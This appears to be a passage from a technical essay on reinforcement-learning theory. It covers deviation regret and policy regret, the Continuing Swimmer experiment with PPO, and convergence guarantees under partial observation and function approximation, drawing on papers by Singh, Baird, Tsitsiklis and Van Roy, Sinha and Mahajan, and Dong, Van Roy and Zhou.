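After any history $h$, the rest of the environment is also an environment, $e_h(h',a) = e(h \cdot h', a)$, where $h \cdot h'$ is $h$ followed by $h'$. In this sense an agent enters a new world at each step, and its own actions help determine which one. Elelimy and colleagues propose judging an agent by how well it is adapted to the worlds it actually enters.

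### Deviation regret

A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policy. For a household robot, it might be "dock whenever the battery is below a third, and otherwise act as planned". An external deviation ignores the agent's plan and always substitutes the same fixed policy. The deviation regret of agent $\lambda$ in environment $e$ over $T$ steps is

$$\rho_T(\phi,\lambda,e) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left( \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{i-t}R_i \,\Big|\, \phi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{i-t}R_i \,\Big|\, \sigma, h_{t-1}\right]\right).$$

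Both expectations start from $h_{t-1}$, the agent's actual history. In the first, the agent applies the deviation to every policy that its learning rule $\sigma$ selects. In the second, it follows $\sigma$ unchanged. $R_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which rewards count. $H$ should be long enough for $\gamma^H$ to be small. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 44 steps ahead has a weight of less than 1%. Discounting restarts at each $t$, so situations late in the agent's life count as much as early ones.

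If the regret is positive, the agent would have done better on average by applying the deviation. The aim is for the regret to approach zero for every deviation in a chosen set $\Phi$.

The idea comes from *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020), which studies repeated games. The paper gives the example of a driver with a list of recommended turns. One deviation ignores the list at a single intersection, and another ignores it from that intersection onwards. The driver may have no regret about the first deviation and a lot about the second. The paper proves that no tractable kind of deviation covers all the others, so a report of zero regret means little unless it specifies $\Phi$, the set of deviations considered. Bounded optimality similarly depends on the designer's choice of environments.

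Elelimy and colleagues illustrate the measure with two states. STAY keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. SWITCH moves it to the other state and gives a reward of −10. The agent starts in state 2, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1/2. Staying there forever gives a discounted return of $2/(1-1/2) = 4$, but the agent doesn't know the rewards. If SWITCH gave a high reward, an agent that never tried it would always miss that reward. A sensible learner therefore explores, and it eventually ends up in state 1.

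From there, staying forever is worth $1/(1-1/2) = 2$, while switching back and then staying is worth $-10 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = -8$. The agent should stay, and it would have no reason to regret doing so.

For other discount factors, switching back is better when

$$-10 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 12\gamma > 11.$$

So the agent should switch back only if $\gamma$ exceeds 11/12. At $\gamma = 0.95$, staying is worth 20 and switching back is worth 28.

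The classical optimal policy implies the same advice, because the Bellman equation also starts from the current state. Deviation regret is also close to weak asymptotic optimality, which averages the gap between the agent's value and the best value from each situation it reaches. The main difference is that deviation regret compares the agent with one change applied throughout, chosen from a set $\Phi$ that can be limited to suit the agent's abilities. If $\Phi$ contains every fixed policy the agent can represent, an agent with no regret does at least as well on average as the best of them. This criterion still uses an optimum, but takes it over a restricted set and from the situations the agent reaches.

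### The effect of a deviation on later situations

Deviation regret leaves out the situations that a different policy would have led the agent into. Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) defined in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, includes them. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by following the alternative policy from the start, with the environment reacting to that policy. By this measure, an agent in the two-state example that explores its way into state 1 is wrong forever after, because it could have stayed in state 2. Elelimy and colleagues see no point in faulting the agent for this once it is in state 1.

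A strong argument for judging agents without an optimal policy is that low policy regret can be impossible to achieve. Suppose that an agent incurs a loss of 1 in every later round if its first action was A, and no loss otherwise. An agent that starts with A with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $p(T-1)$ over $T$ rounds, however well it learns. Every agent has some first action that it takes with positive probability, and an environment can attach the losses to that action. Arora and colleagues conclude that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$. They also prove that such guarantees are possible if the environment's response depends only on the last $m$ actions, so policy regret is still useful where mistakes have short-lived effects.

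Bandit theorists have long objected to ignoring how a deviation would change later situations. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) holds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the player. Elelimy and colleagues answer that deviation regret clearly measures how much the agent would prefer to have applied the deviation in the situations it actually met. They are right, and deviation regret does count a deviation's consequences, though only for $H$ steps.

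The choice of $\gamma$ and $H$ is very important. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the agent in state 1 never regrets staying. Yet over 100 steps, staying earns 100, while switching back earns $-10 + 99 \times 2 = 188$. The verdict of no regret is correct if the owner cares that little about the future. But engineers often choose a discount factor to make training stable, and an agent could then have no regret while earning about half of what was possible.

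### Estimating regret from one run

The agent never sees what the deviation would have earned. Importance sampling estimates it from the agent's own run, by giving more weight to stretches in which the agent happened to act as the deviation would have. If $G_t$ is the discounted reward the agent collected over the $H$ steps from $t$, its weight is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=t}^{t+H-1} \frac{\Pr(a_i \mid \phi(\pi_i))}{\Pr(a_i \mid \pi_i)},$$

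and the estimated regret is the average of $W_t G_t - G_t$ over the run.

For example, suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at random, the deviation is always to pull the left one, and $H$ is 3. A stretch of three left pulls has a weight of $2^3 = 8$, and any other stretch has a weight of 0. On average, one stretch in eight consists only of left pulls, so the weighted average correctly estimates the result of the deviation without a simulator or a second run.

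Elelimy and colleagues prove that this estimator is consistent if the agent takes every action with probability at least some fixed $c > 0$ at every step. Consistency means that, for any margin of error, the probability that the estimate is within that margin of the true value approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The result holds for any environment and doesn't require the Markov property or resets. When $\gamma < 1$, there is also a consistent estimator for an infinite horizon.

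But a long horizon makes the estimate very noisy, because the weights can be as large as $c^{-H}$. With two levers and a horizon of 20, only about one stretch in a million counts, and it has a weight of 1,048,576. In the bound behind the proof, the number of steps needed grows at least as fast as $c^{-2H}$. Other forms of importance sampling can reduce the noise, as Elelimy and colleagues point out, but a comparison over hundreds of steps would remain difficult.

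The required randomness also prevents an agent from reaching zero regret against a policy that doesn't explore. Suppose that an agent in the two-state example chooses SWITCH 5% of the time in both states. Its reward averages 0.925 a step, and over an infinite horizon its regret for not always staying is 1.15 and never shrinks. The agent could restrict $\Phi$ to policies that explore as much as it does. It could instead explore less and less over time, but then the theorem's fixed $c$ would no longer apply. An agent also has to reduce its regret as well as measure it, and Elelimy and colleagues don't give an algorithm that drives regret to zero in every environment.

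### Comparing two agents

Deviation regret can't be used to rank agents. Two agents in the same environment soon have different histories, and deviation regret compares each agent with alternatives in the situations that agent reaches. In the two-state example, an agent that stays in state 1 has no regret and earns a reward of 1 per step. Another agent leaves state 2 about once every hundred steps and immediately returns. It incurs regret each time it leaves, but it earns about 1.76 per step, and most owners would prefer it.

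Elelimy and colleagues call this a fair objection but reply that expected reward can also rank agents badly. Suppose an agent must first choose LEFT or RIGHT without any information. LEFT leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. RIGHT leads to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that picks LEFT by default will earn more than a brilliant learner that picks RIGHT, even if the learner eventually wins most of its games.

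This is a good reason not to rank agents on a single environment, but a weaker reason to give up ranking, because an experimenter can average over many environments, including ones in which LEFT leads to Go. The luck of the first choice then cancels out, and the better learner scores higher. Bounded optimality uses this kind of average. Elelimy and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may still need expected reward, and they recommend deviation regret for checking whether an agent is adapting well.

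### Places where nothing can be learned

An agent could also reduce its regret by going somewhere where no policy does better than another. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which the environment always imposes the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does. By repeating that action, the algorithm keeps its ordinary regret low without reducing its own loss, because the alternatives it is compared with do just as badly.

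Elelimy and colleagues propose slowly lengthening the horizon during the run, so that it eventually includes the benefit of a deviation that leads out of such a place. In the two-state example without discounting, an agent in state 1 earns $H$ by staying and $2(H-1) - 10$ by switching back, so it starts to regret staying once the horizon reaches 13 steps. But noise limits how quickly the horizon can grow. Even if the agent takes each of its two actions half the time, $c^{-2H}$ passes a billion at a horizon of 15. This estimator would be practically unable to detect an exit whose benefit takes a thousand steps to appear.

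A longer horizon also doesn't help if the agent can't leave the state it is in. An agent at the bottom of a staircase that it can't climb has no regret, because no policy would do better from there. Asymptotic optimality has the same defect. Elelimy and colleagues accept this result, since the agent is doing the best it can in the world it is in. That is a reasonable judgement of the agent's present behaviour, but someone buying a robot for a house with stairs wants to know how likely it is to fall, which has to be measured from the top of the stairs.

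### The Continuing Swimmer

Elelimy and colleagues tested the measure on Swimmer, a simulated chain of jointed segments that earns reward by moving forward. Researchers normally restart it at regular intervals, but the version called Continuing Swimmer never restarts. The learner was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They ran it with its common default settings for 50 million steps on each of 10 random seeds. Every run learned for a while, some longer than others, but all ten had failed after about 20 million steps.

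A graph of average reward would show the collapse but not its cause. The swimmer might have reached a position from which no policy could recover. To check this, Elelimy and colleagues saved copies of the network's weights during training and used them as the deviations. They chose the best copy for each run and sampled its returns from various points in that run's history. Where the learner had failed, the copy almost always did better, so the regret was positive.

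The network could therefore represent a good policy, and training had already produced one. The agent failed because PPO's later updates destroyed that policy. The comparison with saved copies is a neat test, and it provides convincing evidence against PPO with these settings.

The Swimmer result is much weaker evidence about the foundations. Swimmer's physics never changes, and an agent that had stopped learning at the right moment would have done better than the one that continued. That agent would have kept a fixed policy, which is the kind of product Elelimy and colleagues want to stop looking for. PPO with a neural network also has no guarantee of reaching an optimal policy, so its collapse doesn't contradict any convergence theorem. Elelimy and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the experiment either, since it assumes finitely many actions and Swimmer's joints take continuous torques.

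The lack of resets may not have caused the failure. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran PPO and three other algorithms on Swimmer without resets for 3 million steps, and none learned well in most runs. This was partly because the simulator lets the measured angle of the front segment grow without limit. In one run with an algorithm called TD3, the angle drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the network kept receiving values it had not encountered before. When Wan and colleagues expressed the same angles within a single turn, the three other algorithms improved by between 347% and 1,608%. Occasional random resets improved those three by at least 370%, but improved PPO by only 9%.

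PPO can also collapse with resets. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* trained a simulated ant to walk with constant friction. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most units in the network had become dormant. Continual backprop, which keeps adding fresh units, did much better. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in several simulated robots and largely prevented them by capping the size of each weight.

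Researchers still do not agree on why this happens. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point to the random noise that PPO adds to its actions to explore, which tends to shrink during training. They prove that under certain conditions the size of the gradient grows at least in inverse proportion to the noise, so a tenfold drop in noise makes the gradient at least ten times as large and the updates less stable. In all of these explanations, the cause is the way PPO trains its network. If one of the remedies works on the Continuing Swimmer, PPO might learn there without regret, and the experiment would no longer count against traditional methods.

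Comparing a learner with its own past is useful. Behdin and colleagues recommend deviation regret for deployed systems because average reward is misleading when some failures are irreversible. For a company like Cursor, a natural deviation would be reverting to last month's weights. An A/B test against that frozen copy would measure the regret directly, without importance sampling. A positive regret would mean a month of further learning had made the model worse.

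## How much convergence theory survives partial observation and approximation

The Q-learning theorem assumes that the agent sees the environment state and keeps a separate table entry for every state and action. A household robot can do neither, and the four positions differ on how much of the guarantee still applies to it. A problem with only two states shows how much an agent can lose.

### Two states that look the same

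Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe an environment with two actions, A and B, and two states that look the same to the agent. A is the right action in one state and B is the right action in the other. The right action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

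If the agent always chooses A, it earns $R$ at most once. After that it stays in the state where A is wrong, and it loses $R$ at every step. The same happens with B, so the best fixed action has a long-run average reward of $-R$. An agent that flips a coin is right half the time and averages 0. Randomizing therefore raises the average reward by $R$ per step here, whereas in an MDP it never improves on the best deterministic policy.

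An agent with one bit of memory can average $+R$ by remembering its last action and choosing the other one. After A, the agent is always in the state where B is right, because A either moved it there or was wrong and left it there. By the same reasoning, A is right after B. The agent therefore makes at most one mistake, on its first step.

More computation can't replace this bit of memory. Without memory, the agent has the same input at every step, so however long it calculates, it can only choose A with some fixed probability $q$. Its average reward is then $-R(2q-1)^2$, which is never above 0. Memory works here because the agent's past reveals the hidden state.

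Singh and colleagues point out that an algorithm designed for MDPs can do much worse when observations are only slightly incomplete, since confusing just two states can reduce performance by any amount, depending on the size of $R$.

Hidden states also undermine the usual definition of an optimal policy as one that is best from every starting state. An MDP always has such a policy. But suppose a robot without memory enters identical-looking hallways from the kitchen and the study, and should turn left from the kitchen and right from the study. Turning left more often improves its results from the kitchen and worsens them from the study, so no memoryless policy is best from both rooms. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend average reward, which gives each policy a single score. They also show that when the discounted value of each observation is weighted by how often the agent meets it,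 the total equals the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Maximising this total therefore selects the same policies for every discount factor.

### The cost of a general repair

One bit is enough in this example because the environment is tiny. In general, an agent loses nothing by acting on its belief state, but working out the best action for each belief may be extremely hard. Abel and Herrmann cite two classic results about planning with a known model. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem. In 2003 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable.

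The number of possible plans gives some idea of the difficulty. With two actions and two observations, a ten-step plan has to specify an action for each of 1,023 sequences of observations, so there are about $10^{308}$ plans.

Discounting makes the infinite-horizon case easier to approximate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.0003 in total, so the best 100-step plan is nearly optimal. But finding that plan is a finite-horizon problem, which is still very hard in the worst case.

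A learning agent can't compute its belief state because it doesn't know the environment's probabilities. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, therefore study agents that need no model to update a simpler summary of their history, such as the last few observations.

Some summaries lose nothing. Sinha and Mahajan call an agent state an information state if it meets two conditions after every history and action:

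- It gives the same expected reward as the whole history does.
- It gives the same probabilities for the next agent state as the whole history does.

An agent that plans with an information state as if it were the state of an MDP does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history. In the two-state example, the last action is an information state from the second step onwards. A blank memory is not, because the expected reward of action A is $R$ if the last action was B and $-R$ if it was A. Many practical agents use the last few frames of a video, which are usually not an information state either.

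### Q-learning with an incomplete agent state

Q-learning can still converge when the agent state is not an information state. Singh and colleagues prove this for an agent that looks only at its latest observation. The agent must follow a fixed exploration policy that tries every action in every situation, and its step sizes must meet the usual conditions and never increase. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) proves a similar result for agent states with memory and for the regularised methods that practitioners often use.

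In both cases, the table converges to the optimal action values of an artificial MDP whose states are the agent's own. Let $\zeta_\mu(x \mid z)$ be the long-run probability that the environment is in state $x$ when the agent state is $z$ and the agent explores with policy $\mu$. The artificial reward is

$$r_\mu(z,a) = \sum_x \zeta_\mu(x \mid z)\, R(x,a),$$

and the same weights determine the artificial transition probabilities. The limit therefore depends on how the agent explored.

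In the two-state example, suppose an agent without memory explores by choosing A 60% of the time. It then spends 60% of its time in the state where B is right, so the average reward is $0.2R$ for B and $-0.2R$ for A. Q-learning converges to values that favour B and predict an average reward of $0.2R$ a step. If the agent then always chooses B, it loses $R$ a step. An agent that explored by choosing B 60% of the time would settle on A and do just as badly.

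In an MDP, Q-learning converges to the same values under any exploration policy, as long as the agent keeps trying everything. This is one of Q-learning's main attractions, but here the values do depend on the exploration policy. The theorems also don't cover an agent that acts on what it has learned so far. Such an agent would start choosing B most of the time, which would make A look better, and its preference could keep reversing.

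Regularisation can reduce the loss. With entropy regularisation, the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q(z,a)}$, so a small $\beta$ keeps its choices close to random. With $R = 1$ and the same exploration policy, the agent ends up choosing A 40% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and loses only 0.04 a step. With $\beta = 10$, it almost always chooses B and loses 0.93 a step. Sinha and colleagues see it as a big advantage that their method usually learns a random policy, because random policies can outperform deterministic ones when the agent state is incomplete.

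They also analyse a version in which the agent rotates through several tables. With two tables, one for odd steps and one for even steps, the agent has enough memory to represent the optimal policy in the example, but whether Q-learning finds that policy still depends on exploration. If the agent slightly favours A on odd steps and B on even steps while exploring, it learns to alternate and earns $R$ a step. If it favours A on every step, B ends up with the higher value in both tables.

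Part of the problem is bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate from another. Suppose a robot leaves a room equally often by a left and a right door, which lead to identical-looking hallways. The left hallway ends in a reward of 2 and the right one in no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values of going through the two doors are 1.8 and 0. TD(0), the simplest temporal-difference method, updates the value of each observation from the reward and the estimated value of the next observation. It learns a value of 1 for "hallway" and therefore 0.9 for both doors. A robot that averaged the discounted rewards it received after each door would get both values right.

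Singh and colleagues use a similar example to show that TD(0) can converge to the wrong values even with a fixed policy. Methods that rely less on one-step estimates often do better. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Loch and Singh got very good results with one such method, Sarsa($\lambda$), in partially observable problems where Q-learning often performs poorly.

### Approximate values

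All the learners so far keep a table with a separate entry for each agent state and action. Such a table may converge to bad values, but its entries stay bounded. If rewards never exceed 1 in size and every entry starts below $1/(1-\gamma)$ in size, no update can push an entry past that limit. This bound is no longer guaranteed when many states share the same weights, as in a neural network.

Leemon Baird published the best-known example in 1995. The version in Sutton and Barto's textbook has six upper states and one lower state, and every reward is 0. The agent estimates the value of always moving to the lower state, but it explores in a way that visits all seven states equally often. It uses eight weights, and estimates the value of upper state $i$ as $2w_i + w_8$ and the value of the lower state as $w_7 + 2w_8$.

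The correct values are all 0, and the agent can represent them exactly by setting every weight to 0. Suppose it starts with $w_7 = 10$ and every other weight at 1, so each upper state has a value of 3 and the lower state a value of 12. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every state's estimate moves towards $0.99 \times 12 = 11.88$. The updates for the six upper states raise $w_8$ much more than the update for the lower state reduces it. Any rise in $w_8$ raises the lower state's value by twice as much, which raises the target for all seven states. With a step size of 0.01, one update averaged over the seven states raises the lower state's value from 12 to about 12.15, and the weights keep growing without limit as the updates continue.

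The failure here comes from combining shared weights, bootstrapping and learning about one policy while following another. Lack of capacity and partial observation don't cause it, because the agent can represent the correct values and sees every state. If the agent followed the policy it was evaluating, it would stay in the lower state, and its value estimate there would shrink to 0.

That observation is the basis of a positive result. In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning converges when the value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the agent learns from the states that its policy actually visits, under standard conditions on the step sizes and the environment. For TD(0), the learned values $\hat V$ satisfy

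$$\lVert \hat V - V^\pi \rVert \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \min_w \lVert V_w - V^\pi \rVert,$$

where $V_w$ is the estimate with weights $w$. The bars denote the root-mean-square error, weighted by how often policy $\pi$ visits each state.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, so when the best available fit is off by 0.5, the bound allows an error of 50, half the range of possible values. A tighter bound has the factor $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is about 7.1 and limits the error to about 3.5. Let $m$ be the error of the best fit and $e$ the error of the learned values. The distance between the learned values and the best fit is at most $\gamma e$, so by Pythagoras's theorem $e^2 \le m^2 + \gamma^2 e^2$, which gives $e \le m/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$.

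The result concerns the evaluation of a fixed policy. An agent searching for a better policy has to keep changing the one it follows, and Q-learning estimates the values of a policy other than the one it follows, as in Baird's example. Q-learning with shared weights therefore has no general guarantee of convergence. It may still work well in practice, as the deep Q-network did on many Atari games.

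### Approximate information states

For a planner with an incomplete agent state, there is a bound on the loss in reward. Subramanian, Sinha, Seraj and Mahajan developed the theory of approximate information states, which relaxes the two conditions for an information state. Suppose that, after every history and action, the agent state predicts the expected reward to within $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that it predicts the probability of any set of next agent states to within $\delta$. If the agent follows the policy that would be optimal if these predictions were exact, it loses at most

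$$\frac{2(\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\, D)}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. $D$ is the gap between the highest and lowest values that the agent's model assigns to its states. Each step contributes an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the reward and $\gamma\delta D$ in the value of what follows, and the denominator adds these errors up over time. The factor of 2 allows for the agent both overrating its own policy and underrating the best one.

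With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both errors at 0.01, $D$ is at most 10, so the loss is at most 2, where the largest possible return is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $D$ could be as large as 100, and the bound would then be 200, twice the largest possible return. At the same $\gamma$, the bound is still informative if no situation is much worse than another. For example, if the robot can recover quickly from any mistake, so that $D$ is only 5, the bound is about 12 out of 100.

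For the robot in the four-cell corridor, a natural candidate is its belief state rounded to two decimals. Rounding once changes the predictions very little. But each update starts from a belief that is already rounded, so errors can build up unless new observations correct them. In the corridor, seeing the dock removes all the accumulated error. In a house with no such landmarks, a small rounding error at each step wouldn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

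A robot near a staircase may need a guarantee about the worst case rather than the average. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) replaces probabilities with sets of possible outcomes. It compares the costs and next agent states possible given the whole history with those possible given only the agent state. Every outcome in one set must be within $\varepsilon$ of some outcome in the other. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that a planner using summaries of this kind has bounded loss. Its reinforcement-learning example is a toy problem, and it leaves open how to build good summaries for realistic problems.

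### A learner for any environment

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, prove a bound for an agent that has no model and learns from a single run. Each observation can depend on everything that has happened so far, as in the history process behind deviation regret. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent aims to maximise average reward.

The agent's designer supplies a fixed rule that updates a "situational state" after each action and observation. This is the part of the agent state that describes the agent's current circumstances, and it takes finitely many values. The agent also keeps a clock, a table $Q(s,a)$ and a count $N(s,a)$ of how often it has taken action $a$ in situational state $s$. At each step it takes the action with the highest entry, breaking ties at random, and then makes the update

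$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}} \,\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next situational state. This is ordinary Q-learning except for the last term, a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience. The bonus makes rarely tried actions look attractive, so the agent explores without choosing actions at random for the purpose.

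The agent's planning horizon, $\tau = 1/(1-\gamma)$, grows over time, and the agent caps every entry in the table at $\tau$. After 20, 40, 80 steps and so on, it resets its visit counts $N(s,a)$ and sets $\tau$ to the fifth root of the current time. The step size is $\alpha = (1+2\tau)/(N(s,a)+2\tau)$, so the first update to an entry after a reset replaces its old value. After a million steps, the agent plans only about 15 steps ahead, and it needs ten billion steps to reach a horizon of 100.

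The bound depends on how much the situational state leaves out. Let $\phi(h)$ be the situational state after history $h$, and let $Q^\gamma_*(h,a)$ be the optimal action value given the whole history. The distortion at horizon $\tau$ is

$$\Delta_\tau = \max_{s,a}\left( \sup_{h:\,\phi(h)=s} Q^\gamma_*(h,a) \;-\; \inf_{h:\,\phi(h)=s} Q^\gamma_*(h,a) \right).$$

The distortion is the largest difference in optimal value between two histories that the agent cannot tell apart. $\bar\Delta_\tau$ is the largest distortion at any horizon of $\tau$ or more.

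The other important quantity is the reward averaging time $\tau_\pi$ of a policy $\pi$. It is the smallest number for which the policy's expected average reward over $T$ steps, from any history, is within $\tau_\pi/T$ of its long-run average. A policy that recovers slowly from a bad start has a long averaging time.

Let $\tilde\pi$ be the best policy that uses only the situational state, and let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of situational states and actions. Dong and colleagues prove that, after $T$ steps in any environment, the agent's total regret compared with the best achievable average reward is at most

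$$\left(120\sqrt{SA\log(2T^2)} + 5\tau_{\tilde\pi}\right)T^{4/5} + 4\bar\Delta_{\tau_{\tilde\pi}}T + \left(54SA + 18\log T\right)T^{1/5} + 2\tau_{\tilde\pi}^5.$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the regret per step. As $T$ grows, every term except the distortion term shrinks to zero, so the agent's average reward eventually comes within $4\bar\Delta_{\tau_{\tilde\pi}}$ of the best that any agent could achieve, even one with unlimited memory. With a distortion of 0.01, the agent eventually loses at most 0.04 per step, and with no distortion its average reward approaches the optimum.

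The formula does not include the number of environment states, so a robot with 100 situational states has the same bound in a flat and in a city if the distortion and the averaging time are the same. This improves on regret bounds that grow with the number of environment states. But a more complicated environment is likely to increase the distortion and may lengthen the averaging time. Abel and Herrmann describe the final loss as a function of the agent's size and the environment's complexity, which is a fair summary because distortion depends on both.

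A larger agent state can reduce distortion, but it slows learning. To keep the first term of the regret per step constant, $T$ has to grow roughly in proportion to $(SA)^{5/2}$, so an agent with a hundred times as many situational states needs about 100,000 times as many steps.

### When the bound is informative

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 1 per step, so the limiting bound rules nothing out once the distortion reaches 1/4. Staying below this threshold is demanding because distortion compares total future rewards, and these totals must differ by less than a quarter of the largest one-step reward for any two histories that the agent confuses, no matter how many future steps the totals include.

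The two-state example fails this test. With rewards of 1 and 0 instead of $R$ and $-R$, a wrong action earns 1 less than the right one, so an agent without memory has a distortion of 1 at every horizon. The bound then allows a loss of 4 a step. Dong and colleagues use essentially this example, in which the agent earns 1 whenever it changes its action, to argue that the best policy based on the situational state can fall short by the full distortion. Their proof covers only the two policies that always repeat one action, which earn nothing. Choosing by coin flip earns 1/2 a step on average, so the shortfall is half the distortion. Their conclusion is still nearly right, because if the correct action rotates through $k$ possibilities, the distortion is still 1 while every policy without memory averages $1/k$. The shortfall is then $1 - 1/k$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

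The bound is also empty if $\tau_{\tilde\pi}$ is infinite. This happens when the agent can make a mistake that the policy $\tilde\pi$ can never recover from, such as falling down a staircase it can't climb. Even with a finite averaging time of 1,000 steps, the term $5\tau_{\tilde\pi}T^{4/5}$ alone exceeds $T$ until the agent has taken about $3 \times 10^{18}$ steps.

Even with zero distortion and a short averaging time, the bound is uninformative over any practical timescale. With two situational states and two actions, its first term alone exceeds $T$ until about $4 \times 10^{16}$ steps, which would take more than a million years at a thousand steps a second. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that bounds like this tend to be very weak and rarely predict actual performance. They value them mainly for insight into how performance depends on the agent's design.

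Their simulation shows that an agent can do well even when the bound guarantees nothing. The agent runs a service station that handles one customer at a time. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service costs \$0.50 a step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free but has a 1/2 chance of finishing in each step. New customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen waited more than one step. Always choosing fast service earns \$0.50 a step, and always choosing slow service earns about \$0.09.

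The agent's situational state records only whether a customer is present, so it leaves out the station's reputation. With a bad reputation, the station waits about ten steps for each customer, and it has to serve about a dozen quickly before its reputation recovers. It loses roughly \$50 in profit as a result, so the distortion is about 50 when the agent looks far enough ahead. The bound then allows a loss of about \$200 a step, while the best policy earns \$0.50 a step.

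Nevertheless, the Q-learning agent learned that faster service brings in more customers, and its average reward rose well above that of slow service. Three simpler agents, which only estimated the effect of small changes or treated the arrival rate as fixed, never moved away from slow service. The Q-learner succeeded because fast service is the best choice whatever the station's reputation. Distortion measures differences in value, but two histories can differ greatly in value and still have the same best action, so a large distortion doesn't show that an agent state is inadequate.

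For this simulation, Dong and colleagues replaced the sudden resets in their theorem with smoother, tuned schedules. The agent also improved with the original schedules, which the proof covers, but only after a very long time, which makes them impractical.

The theorem may be most useful for what it shows about which states an agent should learn from. Dong and colleagues compare their agent with fitted value iteration, a planning method that uses the environment's rules but gives every state in a group equal weight. In their example, the planner receives only one piece of information about a state, which is whether it belongs to a "good" or a "bad" group. Nearly all the good states give a reward of 0.01 once and then lead to a good hub that gives no reward, while nearly all the bad states give a penalty of 0.01 and lead to a bad hub. At the good hub, the agent can move to the bad hub without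 a penalty or take a penalty to stay.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the planner estimates that the good group is worth $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$ and the bad group $-1$, so it will forgo almost 2 in reward per step to stay at the good hub, where it gets no reward. Random resets put it there about half the time, so it loses about 0.99 per step, nearly a hundred times the distortion of 0.01. The Q-learning agent eventually loses at most 0.04, because it learns mostly from the states it visits. As in Baird's example, the planner's loss comes from giving too much weight to states that the policy rarely visits.

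### Which guarantees carry over

| Classical guarantee | Under partial observation or approximation |
|---|---|
| Some policy is best from every starting point | Holds for beliefs under discounting, but can fail for policies that use only an incomplete agent state |
| Q-learning converges | Holds for a table if the exploration policy is fixed and keeps trying everything, but can fail with shared weights |
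| The limit doesn't depend on how the agent explores | Holds for an information state, but can fail for other agent states |
| The learned policy is optimal | Holds for an information state; otherwise, some algorithms have a bound that depends on what the agent state leaves out |
| The estimated values of a fixed policy become exact | Weakens to an error bound for weighted sums of features, if the agent learns from the states its policy visits |

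A table of values will usually converge even when the agent state is poor, but the policy it converges to may be the worst one available. Dong and colleagues' bound measures loss against the best achievable average reward, so defenders of the optimal policy can fairly argue that this standard still makes sense for a small agent in a huge environment. However, the bound is informative only when the agent state preserves nearly everything of value in the history, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a state.

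The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the agent state's update rule in advance, as do the convergence proofs of Singh and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's result likewise assumes fixed features. Many modern agents learn these as well, for example by training a recurrent neural network to control what the agent remembers. Dong and colleagues expect this to improve performance greatly, but their theorem doesn't cover it. When the update rule changes, the same agent state represents a different set of histories, so the values the agent has learned may no longer apply.

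## Whether greater capacity can free an agent from the limits of being inside its environment

A robot with more memory can tell more situations apart. If its environment were finite and entirely outside it, enough memory would let the robot keep track of everything. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment can never do this. A complete model of the environment would include the agent, and therefore the model itself, so storing the model would take up all the room the agent has.

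### Models that include the agent

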